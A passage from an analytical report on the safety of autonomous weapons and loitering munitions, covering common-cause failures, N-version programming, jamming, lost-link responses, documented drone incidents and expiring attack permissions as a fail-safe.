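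The model divides a part's failures into those that it suffers alone and those that it shares with its duplicates. Beta (β) is the shared fraction. If Q is the probability that one part fails, then for a part and its duplicate:

P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The first term covers a shared cause that disables both parts. The second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide. Take Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, so that each part fails once in 100 missions and a tenth of those failures are shared:

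0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011

If the failures were independent, the chance of both copies failing would be 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. A shared fraction of only one tenth makes a double failure about eleven times as likely. Adding more copies also soon stops helping. A third copy would reduce the chance of total failure to one in a million if failures were independent, but in the beta-factor model it stays at about one in a thousand, because the model assumes that a shared cause always disables every copy. That assumption is too pessimistic for some faults.

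Choosing β is the hard part. Engineers can estimate it from failure records, ask experts or fill in a checklist. One checklist from 1987 gives values from 0.001 for the best designs to 0.30 for the worst. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety electronics, uses 37 questions to reach a value between 1 and 10 percent for sensors, and between 0.5 and 5 percent for the logic units that process their signals. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous, that the standard doesn't explain the scores and that making one or two improvements doesn't change β.

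These ranges would be a poor guide to jamming. In the table of 1,000 missions, 46 percent of link failures coincided with a navigation failure, well above the standard's maximum of 10 percent. The comparison is loose because a radio and a navigation receiver are not duplicates, but the gap is large enough that a reviewer should include jamming as its own event in the fault tree and use β only for the remaining shared causes.

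### One flaw in a hundred munitions

Failures can also coincide across separate weapons, because munitions of one type share any flaw in their software. Suppose an army launches 100 of them in one attack, and each has a 1 percent chance of mistaking a civilian vehicle for a target. The table, which again uses illustrative numbers, compares the results if these errors are independent, if a tenth of them come from a flaw that affects all 100 munitions at once, and if all of them come from such a flaw.

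| Share of errors from a common flaw | Average number of errors per attack | Chance of no errors | Chance of ten or more errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 37% | about 1 in 13 million |
| One tenth | 1 | 40% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| All | 1 | 99% | 1 in 100 |

The average is the same in every row, so a reviewer who reports only the average will miss the difference. With independent errors, the army sees a mistake in most attacks and has many chances to learn. When every error comes from a common flaw, 99 attacks in 100 have no errors, and in the other all 100 munitions choose the wrong target. A good record early in a war is therefore weak evidence that a fleet running a single program is reliable.

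Real flaws would usually fall between these extremes. If the software misclassifies snow-covered tractors as tanks, only the munitions that encounter such tractors will make the error. Nuclear engineers have a similar problem with neighbouring reactors, and the handbook of the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, lists an "interim approach" to it.

Scharre considers this one of the main differences between autonomous weapons and people. People make mistakes too, but he thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands would make exactly the same one in the same way. This seems right for mistakes that come from eyesight or temperament, but less so for those that come from training. The Patriot crews of 2003 had all learned to trust the same software, so their judgement was less independent than one would expect from the number of crews. Requiring human approval for each attack reduces the risk of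 mass error most when the operators have information that the software lacks.

The damage from a common flaw also depends on how many munitions are in the air when someone notices it. Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radar. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its crew has chosen, while the Harpy can spend more than two and a half hours searching for one. With either weapon, the crew can stop launching after the first mistake, but it may be unable to recall the Harpies already in the air. There will also be more of them in the air, because each flies for much longer.

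### Twenty-seven programs for one task

If identical software makes failures coincide, an army could use different software. In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification without consulting each other, and the machine follows the majority output. If the teams make independent mistakes, two of three programs will almost never be wrong at once.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, worked separately on a task from an aerospace company. They had to write a program that read simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each of the 27 resulting programs had to pass 200 test cases before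 the experiment began. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another program that they had strong reason to trust.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right in more than 99 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so that their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

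The common faults examined all involved programs from both universities, so sharing a classroom doesn't explain the result. Some parts of the task were harder than others. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but not with a computer's rounded numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. Experience didn't prevent shared faults either, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several.

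Voting still reduced failures. In a later paper, Knight and Leveson put the average failure rate at 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for a group of three, about seventeen times lower. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for three would have been about one in a million, some forty times lower again. Using different software is therefore worthwhile, but a designer who multiplies the failure rates will greatly overestimate the benefit.

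Knight and Leveson named several limits of their experiment. It covered one task, the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and the result might not extend to other software. They also counted a program as failing if any of 241 results was wrong. Only one of these was the launch decision, so some of the failures would not have changed what the weapon did.

Critics at UCLA, led by Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, objected that the students had worked too casually and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that published failure rates, and that they could find no sign that the critics had tested whether failures were independent. A NASA group that included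 one of the critics later ran the same analysis on 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's and reached the same conclusion. Knight and Leveson also found that programs could fail on the same input because of different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code, so comparing lists of bugs isn't enough to show that two programs will fail separately.

Copies of a physical part can fail independently because they wear out at different times. Software doesn't wear out, and *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that the benefit of having several versions depends on how far their design faults cause independent failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that for software that must almost never fail, no experiment can justify assuming independence,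 and the other arguments for independence are too weak to treat it as an axiom.

The question has become practical again because language models have made programs easy to write. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun to experiment with producing many versions from one specification. Tests are needed to show whether these versions fail independently, especially if they all come from one model. The same doubt applies to target recognition. Two programs from rival companies may both mistake a tractor under a tarpaulin for a tank if neither company had pictures of covered tractors. Adding votes from other programs with the same gap in their data won't correct the error.

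### Are some accidents inevitable?

These calculations cover only the combinations of failures that someone has thought of. Perrow's theory of normal accidents holds that machines that are both complex and tightly coupled will always have combinations that no one has foreseen. Tightly coupled parts have "no slack or buffer or give" between them, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in.

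His main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which Scharre retells. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the light that showed this. The reactor shut down but kept producing heat. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure but then stuck open, and its warning light also failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one.

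Neither β nor a row in a table would have covered this accident. The seal and the repair tag had no common cause and no obvious sequence, so an analyst would have had no reason to put them in the same branch of a tree. Perrow concluded that society must either accept the risk of such accidents, redesign the systems radically or shut them down.

Two studies applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2016. Scharre warns that designers may be unable to estimate the rate of such accidents in advance, and that without a person to approve each attack, a weapon can do more damage before anyone corrects it. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), reaches a similar conclusion and emphasizes machine learning. Even the people who run a trained neural network don't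 fully understand how it reaches its results, so some of the interactions that could cause an accident are hidden from the start.

UNIDIR also argues that redundancy can itself cause accidents, because every extra part can fail or interact with the rest. If a munition has two navigation receivers, for example, software must choose between them, and a fault in that software can make both useless. Redundancy may also encourage risk, because a crew that trusts the backup may launch closer to a village than it otherwise would.

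Supporters of high reliability theory disagree with Perrow, pointing to aircraft carrier crews, air traffic control centres and nuclear plants, which run dangerous technology with fewer accidents than one would expect. They say such organisations put safety first, use duplication to build reliable systems from unreliable parts, let people on the spot respond to surprises, train constantly and learn from mistakes. UNIDIR reproduces a table by the political scientist Scott Sagan that compares these claims with Perrow's. In Perrow's more pessimistic view, safety always competes with other goals, organisations cannot train for accidents nobody has imagined, and blame and faulty reporting get in the way of learning.

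UNIDIR doubts that the methods of these organisations carry over to weapons that operate largely apart from people. That is a fair objection to relying on them once a weapon is in flight. A sailor who sees something odd on a carrier's deck can shout, but a munition out of contact has only the responses its designers gave it. The methods could still help before launch, when crews check settings, inspect fuzes and report near misses. But they would be hard to keep up at the front, where a commander may, in UNIDIR's example, value radio silence above the ability to watch a weapon and shut it down.

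Anything with a probability above zero will happen if people repeat it often enough, so a reviewer who accepts that accidents are "inevitable" still has to ask whether to expect one in a thousand launches or one in ten million, and how many people it could hurt. Perrow's argument also applies less to a simple munition that attacks one kind of target in a small area, because it has fewer hidden interactions than a swarm whose members exchange data and divide up targets. Scharre accepts that the risk from very simple autonomous weapons may be manageable if operators use them only in limited, controlled settings.

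### What an enemy does to the numbers

Scharre observes that everyone at a nuclear plant wants it to run safely, whereas a weapon has an opponent who is trying to make it fail. With the illustrative munition, the number of double failures depends heavily on how much the enemy jams, even though the munition itself doesn't change. Without jamming, the link fails on 2 percent of missions and navigation on 1 percent, independently, so both fail on 0.02 percent. An army that flew 10,000 peacetime missions would expect about two double failures. At the front, with jamming on 30 percent of missions, it would expect about 900. If the enemy brought up more jammers and covered 80 percent of missions, the expected number would rise to about 2,400.

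More peacetime flying would make the estimate of 0.02 percent more precise, but it would still be an estimate for peacetime, not combat. Engineers know a milder version of this problem, since parts fail more often in heat or vibration, and they can test for it by heating and shaking the parts. But an enemy, unlike heat or vibration, adapts by looking for the cause that disables the most safeguards at once and repeating whatever works.

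Jamming is also unlikely to be spread evenly over missions. Armies protect what they value, so a munition is more likely to lose its link near a headquarters or a column of tanks than over an empty field. It is also most likely to find a target there. An average over all missions therefore understates the chance that a munition is cut off when it attacks, even if the average includes only flights from the war.

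For these reasons, separate figures for jammed and unjammed missions are more useful to a commander than a single overall probability. A reviewer could report, for example, that "both fail on about 30 percent of jammed missions and almost never on others". The commander can then judge the risk for a particular mission, because he or she may know more than the reviewer about how much jamming to expect over a particular village that night. The 30 percent figure will need revising as the enemy's equipment changes.

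### Removing the shared cause

Rausand and Lundteigen divide a shared cause of failure into a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is what goes wrong, and the coupling factor is whatever exposes several components to it, such as the same design, software, location or maintenance staff. Engineers can work on either. In a factory, they can often deal with the root cause by keeping dust out or training the staff better. The designer of a munition cannot stop the enemy from jamming, so most of the effort has to go into reducing the coupling.

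One way is diversity, or doing the same job by different means. A second satellite receiver of the same type would barely help the munition in the table, because jamming that blocks one would block both. A map-matching camera works without radio. Suppose it fails on 10 percent of missions, for reasons unrelated to jamming, such as fog. The munition would then lose both its link and its position on about 9 missions in 1,000 instead of 90. But this tenfold gain again assumes that the failures are independent. If armies prefer to move their vehicles in fog, and jam hardest when they move, the camera will tend to fail on the same missions as the satellite receiver.

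People can supply diversity as well. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. He was right, as sunlight on clouds had set off the false alarm. As Scharre tells it, Petrov reasoned that an American first strike with only five missiles made no sense. His check was valuable because it didn't come from the satellites. If he had only looked at the same data again, he might have confirmed the error.

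According to Rausand and Lundteigen, some industries avoid diversity because it adds complexity and gives mechanics who maintain two kinds of equipment more ways to make mistakes. An army that ran three different recognition programs across its munitions would be less likely to see all of them fail together, but it would have to test and update all three, and on a fixed budget each might get a third of the attention.

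Separating parts keeps one event from affecting several of them. Designers can put safety functions on their own processor, give them their own power supply and run their cables along different sides of the airframe. Commanders can also separate munitions in time. If a crew launches ten of a hundred munitions and waits for the results before launching more, a flaw they all share can affect ten instead of a hundred. This weakens the attack, and the crew learns nothing during the pause if jamming cuts off the reports.

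The U.S. Department of Defense's guide for unmanned systems addresses common-cause and single-point failures in its precept DSP-10. The department explains that an unmanned machine needs its own safeguards against failures that a crew on board would have prevented, and that more autonomous machines need stronger fail-safe mechanisms. It strongly prefers safeguards built into the design to procedural ones.

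A weapon should have at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent an unwanted launch, release or arming. Software should store safety data in more than one area of memory and compare the copies before using them. Each drone in a swarm should have its own redundant navigation, so that the swarm doesn't lose its guidance all at once. Designers should also set redundant responses to failure in advance, such as a time limit on lost communication.

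However, DSP-10 sets no target for β and gives no test of whether two features are independent. Under the guidance on messages, for example, safety-related commands should need at least two independent, validated messages in the right order, which protects well against accidental firing. But two messages sent over one radio link are not independent when someone jams it. A designer who applied the same rule to the stop order would make it harder to deliver, because both messages would have to get through. If each had a 70 percent chance of getting through light jamming and the two were independent, the stop order would arrive only 49 percent of the time.

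## Choosing what the weapon does when it loses contact

A munition that loses its command link keeps flying, so its crew must decide before launch how it will respond, a setting called the lost-link response. Fern and co-authors write in a NASA paper that unmanned aircraft in general typically fly a route back to base, where the crew can regain control over a direct radio link, but that procedures differ a great deal between aircraft and missions. A loitering munition has more options, partly because its crew doesn't expect it to come back.

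### Six possible responses

| Response | What must still work | Whom it endangers | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Motor, steering, battery and a rough position | People below, if the battery runs out | Long-endurance weapons and short interruptions |
| Return | Navigation, a reserve of power and a warhead that cannot detonate | The crew and anyone under the route | Reusable drones and armed aircraft |
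| Land or ditch | Steering and a known empty area | Anyone in that area, then whoever finds the weapon | Weapons over the sea or open country |
| Continue without attacking | Navigation and sensors | Soldiers who were counting on the strike | Weapons that can also scout |
| Continue the attack | Navigation, target recognition and a clock | Civilians and friendly troops near the target | Weapons aimed at fixed military targets |
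| Destroy itself | Power, the fuze and a position over empty ground | People below | Weapons whose capture would help the enemy |

Waiting uses only battery power, and the operator can carry on as before if the link returns. But a munition still cut off when its battery runs low needs another response, so designers can set a sequence, such as circling for two minutes, then heading home, then ditching if it cannot get there.

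Whether continuing the attack is reasonable depends mostly on the target. If a crew has aimed a missile at a bridge, the bridge will be in the same place after the link fails. A munition searching for vehicles has to pick one itself, and its crew can no longer send late warnings. The U.S. Department of Defense's guide for unmanned systems doesn't rule this out, because its precept on firing allows software to give consent instead of a person if the operator set or verified the criteria beforehand.

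### Returning home without navigation

A weapon usually needs an accurate position fix to return, and jamming often removes that fix along with the link, so returning can be a less cautious choice than it sounds. In the illustrative table of 1,000 missions, a munition that relied on satellite navigation to return could not do so on 46 percent of the missions where it lost its link.

Motion sensors can help. If their error is 5 percent of the distance flown (an illustrative figure), the munition will be about 1.5 kilometres off course after the 30-kilometre trip home. It would probably reach friendly territory, but it couldn't land in a particular field, and soldiers who didn't expect it might shoot at it.

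The trip back also uses power. At 50 metres per second, 30 kilometres takes ten minutes, so a munition that can search for forty minutes has to turn back after thirty. The commander gives up a quarter of the search time on every mission for a response that only some missions need. The Department of Defense's guide warns that returning machines can carry unused and possibly armed weapons, and says operators should be able to set alternative recovery points before or during a mission. An empty field well away from the crew would be a sensible choice.

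The response should therefore depend on everything that still works, including navigation as well as the link. If the munition has an accurate position fix, it can return home. If it has lost satellite signals but its camera still matches the map, it can reach a nearby ditching area. If it has neither satellite signals nor a map match, it can only circle roughly where it is or come down with its warhead unarmed, and the designer has to decide which is less dangerous for the kind of ground below.

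### How long to wait before responding

Most interruptions are short. A hill blocks the signal, or the munition banks and its antenna points the wrong way. If the munition flew home every time, it would rarely finish a mission, so designers set a timeout, which is how long contact must be lost before the munition responds.

Suppose that dropouts last 4 seconds on average and follow an exponential distribution, in which short ones are common and long ones increasingly rare. The probability that a dropout lasts longer than a timeout of t seconds is

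P(T > t) = e^(−t/4)

The illustrative table applies this to a munition that flies at 50 metres per second and has 30 such dropouts in a flight.

| Timeout | Dropouts that trigger it | Distance flown before it responds | Chance of at least one false alarm per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 8.2% | 500 m | 92% |
| 20 seconds | 0.7% | 1,000 m | 18% |
| 30 seconds | 0.06% | 1,500 m | 2% |

A 10-second timeout would interrupt almost every flight, even though more than nine in ten dropouts are too short to trigger it. A 20-second timeout would cause far fewer false alarms but would let the munition fly another 500 metres out of contact.

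The right timeout also depends on how common jamming is. Suppose 95 of every 100 silences are ordinary dropouts and 5 are jamming that lasts for minutes. After 10 seconds, about 8 of the dropouts and all 5 cases of jamming are continuing, so the chance that a continuing silence is jamming is 39 percent. After 20 seconds it is 89 percent. Near the front, where perhaps half of all silences are jamming, the chance is 92 percent after just 10 seconds. A munition could therefore use a shorter timeout there than over its own side's rear areas.

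Timeouts of this length don't help during the dive. A dive from 400 metres at 50 metres per second lasts 8 seconds, so a munition that loses its link as the dive begins will hit something before even the 10-second timeout runs out. A supervised weapon needs a separate rule, such as allowing a dive to start only if the link is working at that moment.

One way around the trade-off is to use two timeouts. The munition could start no new attacks after one second without contact, and turn for home only after 20 or 30 seconds. About 78 percent of dropouts would trigger the one-second rule, but each would delay an attack by only 4 seconds on average. Turning for home by mistake might waste the whole mission, so a longer timeout makes sense for that step.

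### Planned and unexpected silence

Sometimes a crew switches off the link so that the enemy can't locate the transmitter, or knowingly sends the munition behind a ridge that blocks the signal. If the software treated this loss of contact as a failure, the munition would abandon a mission that was going to plan.

Two of the Department of Defense's design precepts cover loss of contact. Under DSP-7, which governs changes between states and modes, the machine should enter a safe state if communication is unexpectedly lost for a preset time, and the operator's display should report the loss immediately. The ground station can report the loss without help from the munition, since it only has to detect that status reports have stopped.

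DSP-11 calls for a preconfigured safe state after any failure that affects safety, including the loss or corruption of the link. It also calls for the machine to distinguish planned silence from unexpected silence. A designer could do that with a schedule. If the crew plans for silence from minute 5 of the flight to minute 12, the timeout starts only at minute 12. But jamming that begins at minute 6 then goes unnoticed for six minutes, while the munition flies 18 kilometres.

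The guide's examples for DSP-11 show why the safe state must be chosen carefully. A drone with no return points in its software keeps flying until it is out of range. An unmanned boat with a snapped steering cable enters its preset safe state and spins in circles until it runs out of fuel. The guide suggests a remote shut-off switch for the boat, which would help with a broken cable but not if the link has also failed.

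In another example, a drone is supposed to fly home if it loses its link, but it receives an order to fire just before the link drops. The guide says that if contact returns, the drone and its weapons should default to the "planned or expected state". It isn't obvious whether that means firing or flying home, so the crew and the designer need to agree on this before launch.

### When the response failed or the plan was old

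On 2 August 2010, the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. The Navy had programmed it to return to base if it lost contact, but it flew north-west into restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control by switching to another ground control station. FlightGlobal (2010) gives the distance as 32 kilometres or 20 nautical miles, which don't match. The nautical figure is probably right, because it equals the 23 miles that a Navy captain gave in The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010).

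The Navy blamed a software anomaly that let the helicopter depart from its preprogrammed procedures. According to The Register, the error combined with something a user did. The fleet had already flown more than 1,000 hours by then, but flying in contact with an operator doesn't test the lost-link response, because the software that carries it out isn't in use. Fern and co-authors cite the Fire Scout and a stealth drone that the United States lost in the Middle East in 2011 as evidence that aircraft don't always follow lost-link procedures as their crews expect.

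In 2017 an American MQ-9A Reaper followed its lost-link route and crashed because the route was out of date. One crew flies a Reaper's mission by satellite, and another takes over near the airfield to land it by direct radio. Each crew has its own lost-link route. The US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* found that the landing pilot tried to send the new route after the handover and that his screen briefly showed it as transmitting, but the aircraft never received it.

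About twenty minutes later, as the Reaper approached the runway, another Reaper transmitting at high power on the ground drowned out the approaching aircraft's signals to the landing crew. The crew followed the emergency procedure and cut their own signal to the aircraft to trigger its lost-link response. It climbed and flew away on the mission crew's old route. That route kept the direct-link transmitters off at first, and it led back towards the mission area because nobody had deleted the points the aircraft had already passed. The landing crew had also shut down the satellite modem, so the mission crew couldn't take over again. After two hours and 13 minutes the Reaper ran out of fuel. The Air Force reported no injuries and put the loss at $10.3 million.

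The pilot's screen confirmed that the ground station had sent the route, but not that the aircraft had received it. A safer design would make the aircraft send back its stored route so that the crew could compare it with the route they sent. A munition's crew could make the same check before launch and after every change to the search area.

### Armed aircraft that nobody could control

When no response works, the last safeguard may be to send another aircraft to bring the weapon down. On 13 September 2009, operators lost control of an MQ-9 on a combat mission over Afghanistan. It stayed on a course out of the country, so the Air Force sent a manned aircraft to bring it down, according to the US Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. A spokesman quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* said the order came only after operators had tried every way of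 regaining control.

Air & Space Forces Magazine (2010) later relayed a New York Times report that the drone was armed and heading for Tajikistan. The report was based on Pentagon documents that WikiLeaks had disclosed. A missile from an F-15E destroyed the drone's engine. The controller regained contact at the last minute and steered it into a remote mountainside. The Air Force's short statement doesn't explain why the drone kept to its course, so it is unclear whether its lost-link response failed or it never had a suitable one.

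In April of the same year, another armed aircraft, a Predator carrying a Hellfire missile, failed in the same way. It lost contact with its ground station and crashed without returning to base, according to the US Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009). Investigators sometimes can't explain why a link was lost. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lost Satellite Link Leads to Predator Disappearance in CENTCOM* reports that officials had too little evidence to say why another Predator's satellite link failed in September 2017.

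Russia seems to have had a similar emergency on 5 October 2024, when one of its jets apparently shot down an S-70, a Russian stealth drone weighing more than 20 tonnes, over eastern Ukraine. According to Euromaidan Press' *UK intel*, the British Ministry of Defence thought Russia had probably lost control of the drone, failed to recover it, and destroyed it to keep it out of Ukrainian hands. The wreckage still fell on Ukrainian-held ground.

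Much of this is inference. BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* reports that neither government had commented officially and that analysts considered Ukrainian jamming only a possible cause. Jennings, in *Ukraine conflict*, cautions that the video doesn't establish that the attacker was an Su-57, the fighter most reports named. The S-70 incident therefore provides little evidence about lost-link responses, except that someone apparently chose to shoot the drone down rather than let it continue.

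An F-15E can catch a Reaper, but an army can't send a fighter after each of a hundred small munitions.

### Strike drones that strayed into other countries

In 2026, Ukrainian drones heading for Russia's Baltic ports repeatedly came down in countries that were not at war. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) describes three cases within about 48 hours in March. One hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, another detonated in south-eastern Latvia, and a third crashed in Lithuania after crossing Belarus. Others crashed in Finland that month, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026). In May, drones entered Latvia and hit empty fuel tanks, and the prime minister resigned within days.

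On 19 May, a Romanian fighter shot down a drone over Estonia about 14 minutes after it crossed the border, and the Estonian military reported heavy jamming and spoofing at the time, according to Global News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace* (2026). An Italian fighter shot down another drone over Latvia in August. LBC's *Nato jets scrambled as alliance forced to shoot down 'Russian suicide drone'* says that drone was probably Ukrainian, although the headline calls it Russian. In November, at least four more drones strayed into Baltic airspace in one night, according to Sytas and Golubkova's *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (2026). KURV's *Europe Faces Stray Ukrainian Drones As Kyiv Targets Russian Oil Exports*, written in May, says that nobody had died or been injured recently, and that some of the drones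 had gone undetected until they crashed.

Ukraine says that Russia redirects the drones on purpose. A Ukrainian official made the same claim about spoofing to Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*. Interference is the most likely cause, but intent is harder to establish. Military Times notes that the strays could be a by-product of Russia defending its ports, and that flights of up to 1,000 kilometres magnify small navigation errors. The Auvere power station is less than 50 kilometres from the port of Ust-Luga, which Ukraine was attacking that night. Over 1,000 kilometres, a sideways error of 5 percent would carry a drone that far off course without anyone steering it.

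These drones weren't necessarily autonomous weapons, since a drone that flies to coordinates chosen by its crew doesn't select a target. But a false position would undermine a lost-link response in either kind of drone, and "return home" could send the drone somewhere worse. Both kinds need a preset response for when the drone's position doesn't match the map. Near the Gulf of Finland, the drone could use a camera to distinguish open water from land and ditch there, though it might still hit a ship.

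### Does a fail-safe response reward jamming?

If a munition abandons its attack whenever it loses contact, the enemy has good reason to jam constantly. In the illustrative table, the link failed on 60 percent of jammed missions, so an enemy that jammed every mission could stop 60 attacks in 100 without shooting down any munitions. It would protect its headquarters and artillery, and soldiers would lose the strikes they were counting on. If the enemy's own munitions had no such rule, they would keep attacking after losing contact.

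Russia's interference around its ports aims to keep drones that use satellite navigation from hitting them, a specialist at the German Aerospace Center told Defense News. In *Bring on the unstoppable rise of thinking war machines*, Swope (2024) cites fragile battlefield links as a reason the United States must keep up with its adversaries in AI-enabled weapons. A strict rule for lost contact might not last in practice, because a commander who lost most strikes to it would press for a way to switch it off.

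Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, answers this objection in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He says the enemy is already attacking the weapon's sensors, navigation and communications, and that leaving its permissions unchanged "simply converts uncertainty into permission" without defeating that attack. He proposes that the weapon lose only those permissions whose supporting evidence has failed. It might lose permission to engage but keep permission to navigate, track a target, relay data or move to a designated area. It could still attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed, but would need fresh confirmation from outside to attack others.

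For the munition near the village, the permissions might look like this invented example:

| Action | Link lost | Link and satellite position lost |
|---|---|---|
| Circle and search | Yes | Yes, until the position error grows too large |
| Film and track vehicles | Yes | Yes |
| Attack a tank deep inside the search area | Yes, if the crew allowed it before launch | Only if the camera matches the map |
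| Attack any vehicle near the village | No | No |

Oktenli's reply works only to the extent that the evidence on board is good enough for an attack, because navigating and filming don't destroy a tank. Suppose that 70 of every 100 targets the munition finds while cut off are tanks deep inside the area, and that map matching works for 90 percent of those tanks. The munition could still attack 63 targets. Jamming would protect 37 instead of all 100, so the enemy would gain much less from it, but still something.

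Even 63 may be too optimistic for a cheap munition. If it uses one camera both to match the map and to recognise the target, smoke can defeat both functions, so it lacks the independent sensors that Oktenli has in mind. His article is also a proposal that hasn't been tested in a trial. However, constant jamming can disrupt the enemy's own drones, and Oktenli notes that intermittent interference can be cheaper and harder to locate. If the enemy switches its jamming on and off, designers also have to decide when a munition should get a lost permission back.

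The objection is enough to reject a rule that every lost link must end the attack. It is much weaker against a graded rule, although jamming will still let some targets escape. A reviewer should tell the commander roughly how many, so that nobody is surprised by the escapes during a battle and disables the safeguard.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete engagements within a time frame, an area and other limits that match commanders' and operators' intentions. If a weapon can't do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. Under this policy, losing contact doesn't automatically end an attack.

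A munition that has lost contact can't get that input, so it has to end the engagement once it can no longer stay within its limits. If only the link has failed, the munition may still have a clock and a good position, in which case it can keep to its limits and this clause doesn't forbid the attack. If satellite navigation has failed too and nothing on board can replace it, the munition can't confirm that it is inside the permitted area. The natural reading is that it must then end the engagement, although the clause has no wording on lost navigation and sets no standard for how certain the position must be.

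The directive lists jamming, spoofing and degraded communications among the causes of failure. It calls for designers to minimise failures and their consequences, but explains that this means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", and expressly not achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. The directive is therefore closer to Oktenli's graded permissions than to a blanket rule.

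Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval enters formal development, officials must verify that its design meets the requirement. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. But the requirement also appears in the directive's general policy, which the waiver provision doesn't mention, so a weapon that skips the review should still have to meet it.

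The directive doesn't specify what a weapon should do after it ends an engagement. An aircraft that carries missiles can hold its fire and fly home, but a loitering munition is itself the missile, so its crew still has to choose whether it waits, returns, ditches or destroys itself.

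## Making sure a stop order still works when contact is lost

Whichever lost-link response the crew chooses, someone may learn after launch that the attack should not go ahead. A stop order helps only if it reaches the munition, which jamming often prevents. Designers can try to get more stop orders through, and they can also change how the crew grants permission to attack so that the munition stops without receiving an order.

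A standing permission lets the munition attack until it receives a stop order, so it stays in force if jamming cuts the command link. An expiring permission ends at a set time unless the operator renews it over the link, so it runs out if the link stays jammed.

Suppose the munition near the village has permission to attack that lasts five minutes, and the operator renews it every minute. Jamming cuts the link at minute 12 of the flight, just after a renewal. At minute 15 the crew hears that friendly engineers have driven into the search area, and the operator sends a stop order that never arrives. At minute 18 the software finds one of the engineers' vehicles and scores it as a target. A munition with standing permission would attack, but this one's permission ended at minute 17, so it holds off and carries out its lost-link response.

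If the software had found the vehicle at minute 16, the munition would have attacked in either case. A five-minute permission renewed every minute lets the munition attack for four to five minutes after it loses contact. But the crew knows when that period ends, so at minute 17 they can tell the engineers that the munition should no longer attack, even though they have heard nothing from it. A stop order sent over a bad link doesn't give them that assurance. If no acknowledgement comes back, the operator can't tell whether the munition missed the order or its reply got lost.

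This depends on the munition's clock. Satellite time can disappear along with satellite navigation, and a spoofed signal could supply the wrong time, so a simple onboard counter is better. Even a cheap one drifts by only a few thousandths of a second in five minutes.

### Bombers that turned back without orders

American nuclear bombers followed a similar rule during the Cold War. The U.S. Air Force's 1958 *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* describes it to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Air Force feared that a Soviet attack would destroy its bombers on the ground, but it also expected early warning radars to produce false alarms. It would therefore launch the bombers on a warning and brief the crews to return home from a set point on the route unless they received a "go" word. Missiles could not turn back, so the chief of staff did not want to launch them on an uncertain warning.

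In tests, the "go" word reached 95 percent of the aircraft. Under the rule, the 5 percent that didn't hear it would have gone home without attacking. If crews had instead flown on until they heard a recall order, and that order had also reached 95 percent of them, 5 bombers in every 100 would have carried on towards the Soviet Union after a false alarm.

Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* reported that the turning point varied with every mission and that headquarters would probably recall the bombers long before they reached it. Crews could not arm their weapons until they had passed it. Time compared the rule to the dead man's throttle on a train, which stops the train if the driver's foot or hand comes off the control. The comparison suggests that the operator should have to do something to renew a munition's permission. Renewals sent automatically by the ground station would show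 only that the radio was working, because they would continue even if the operator had left the room.

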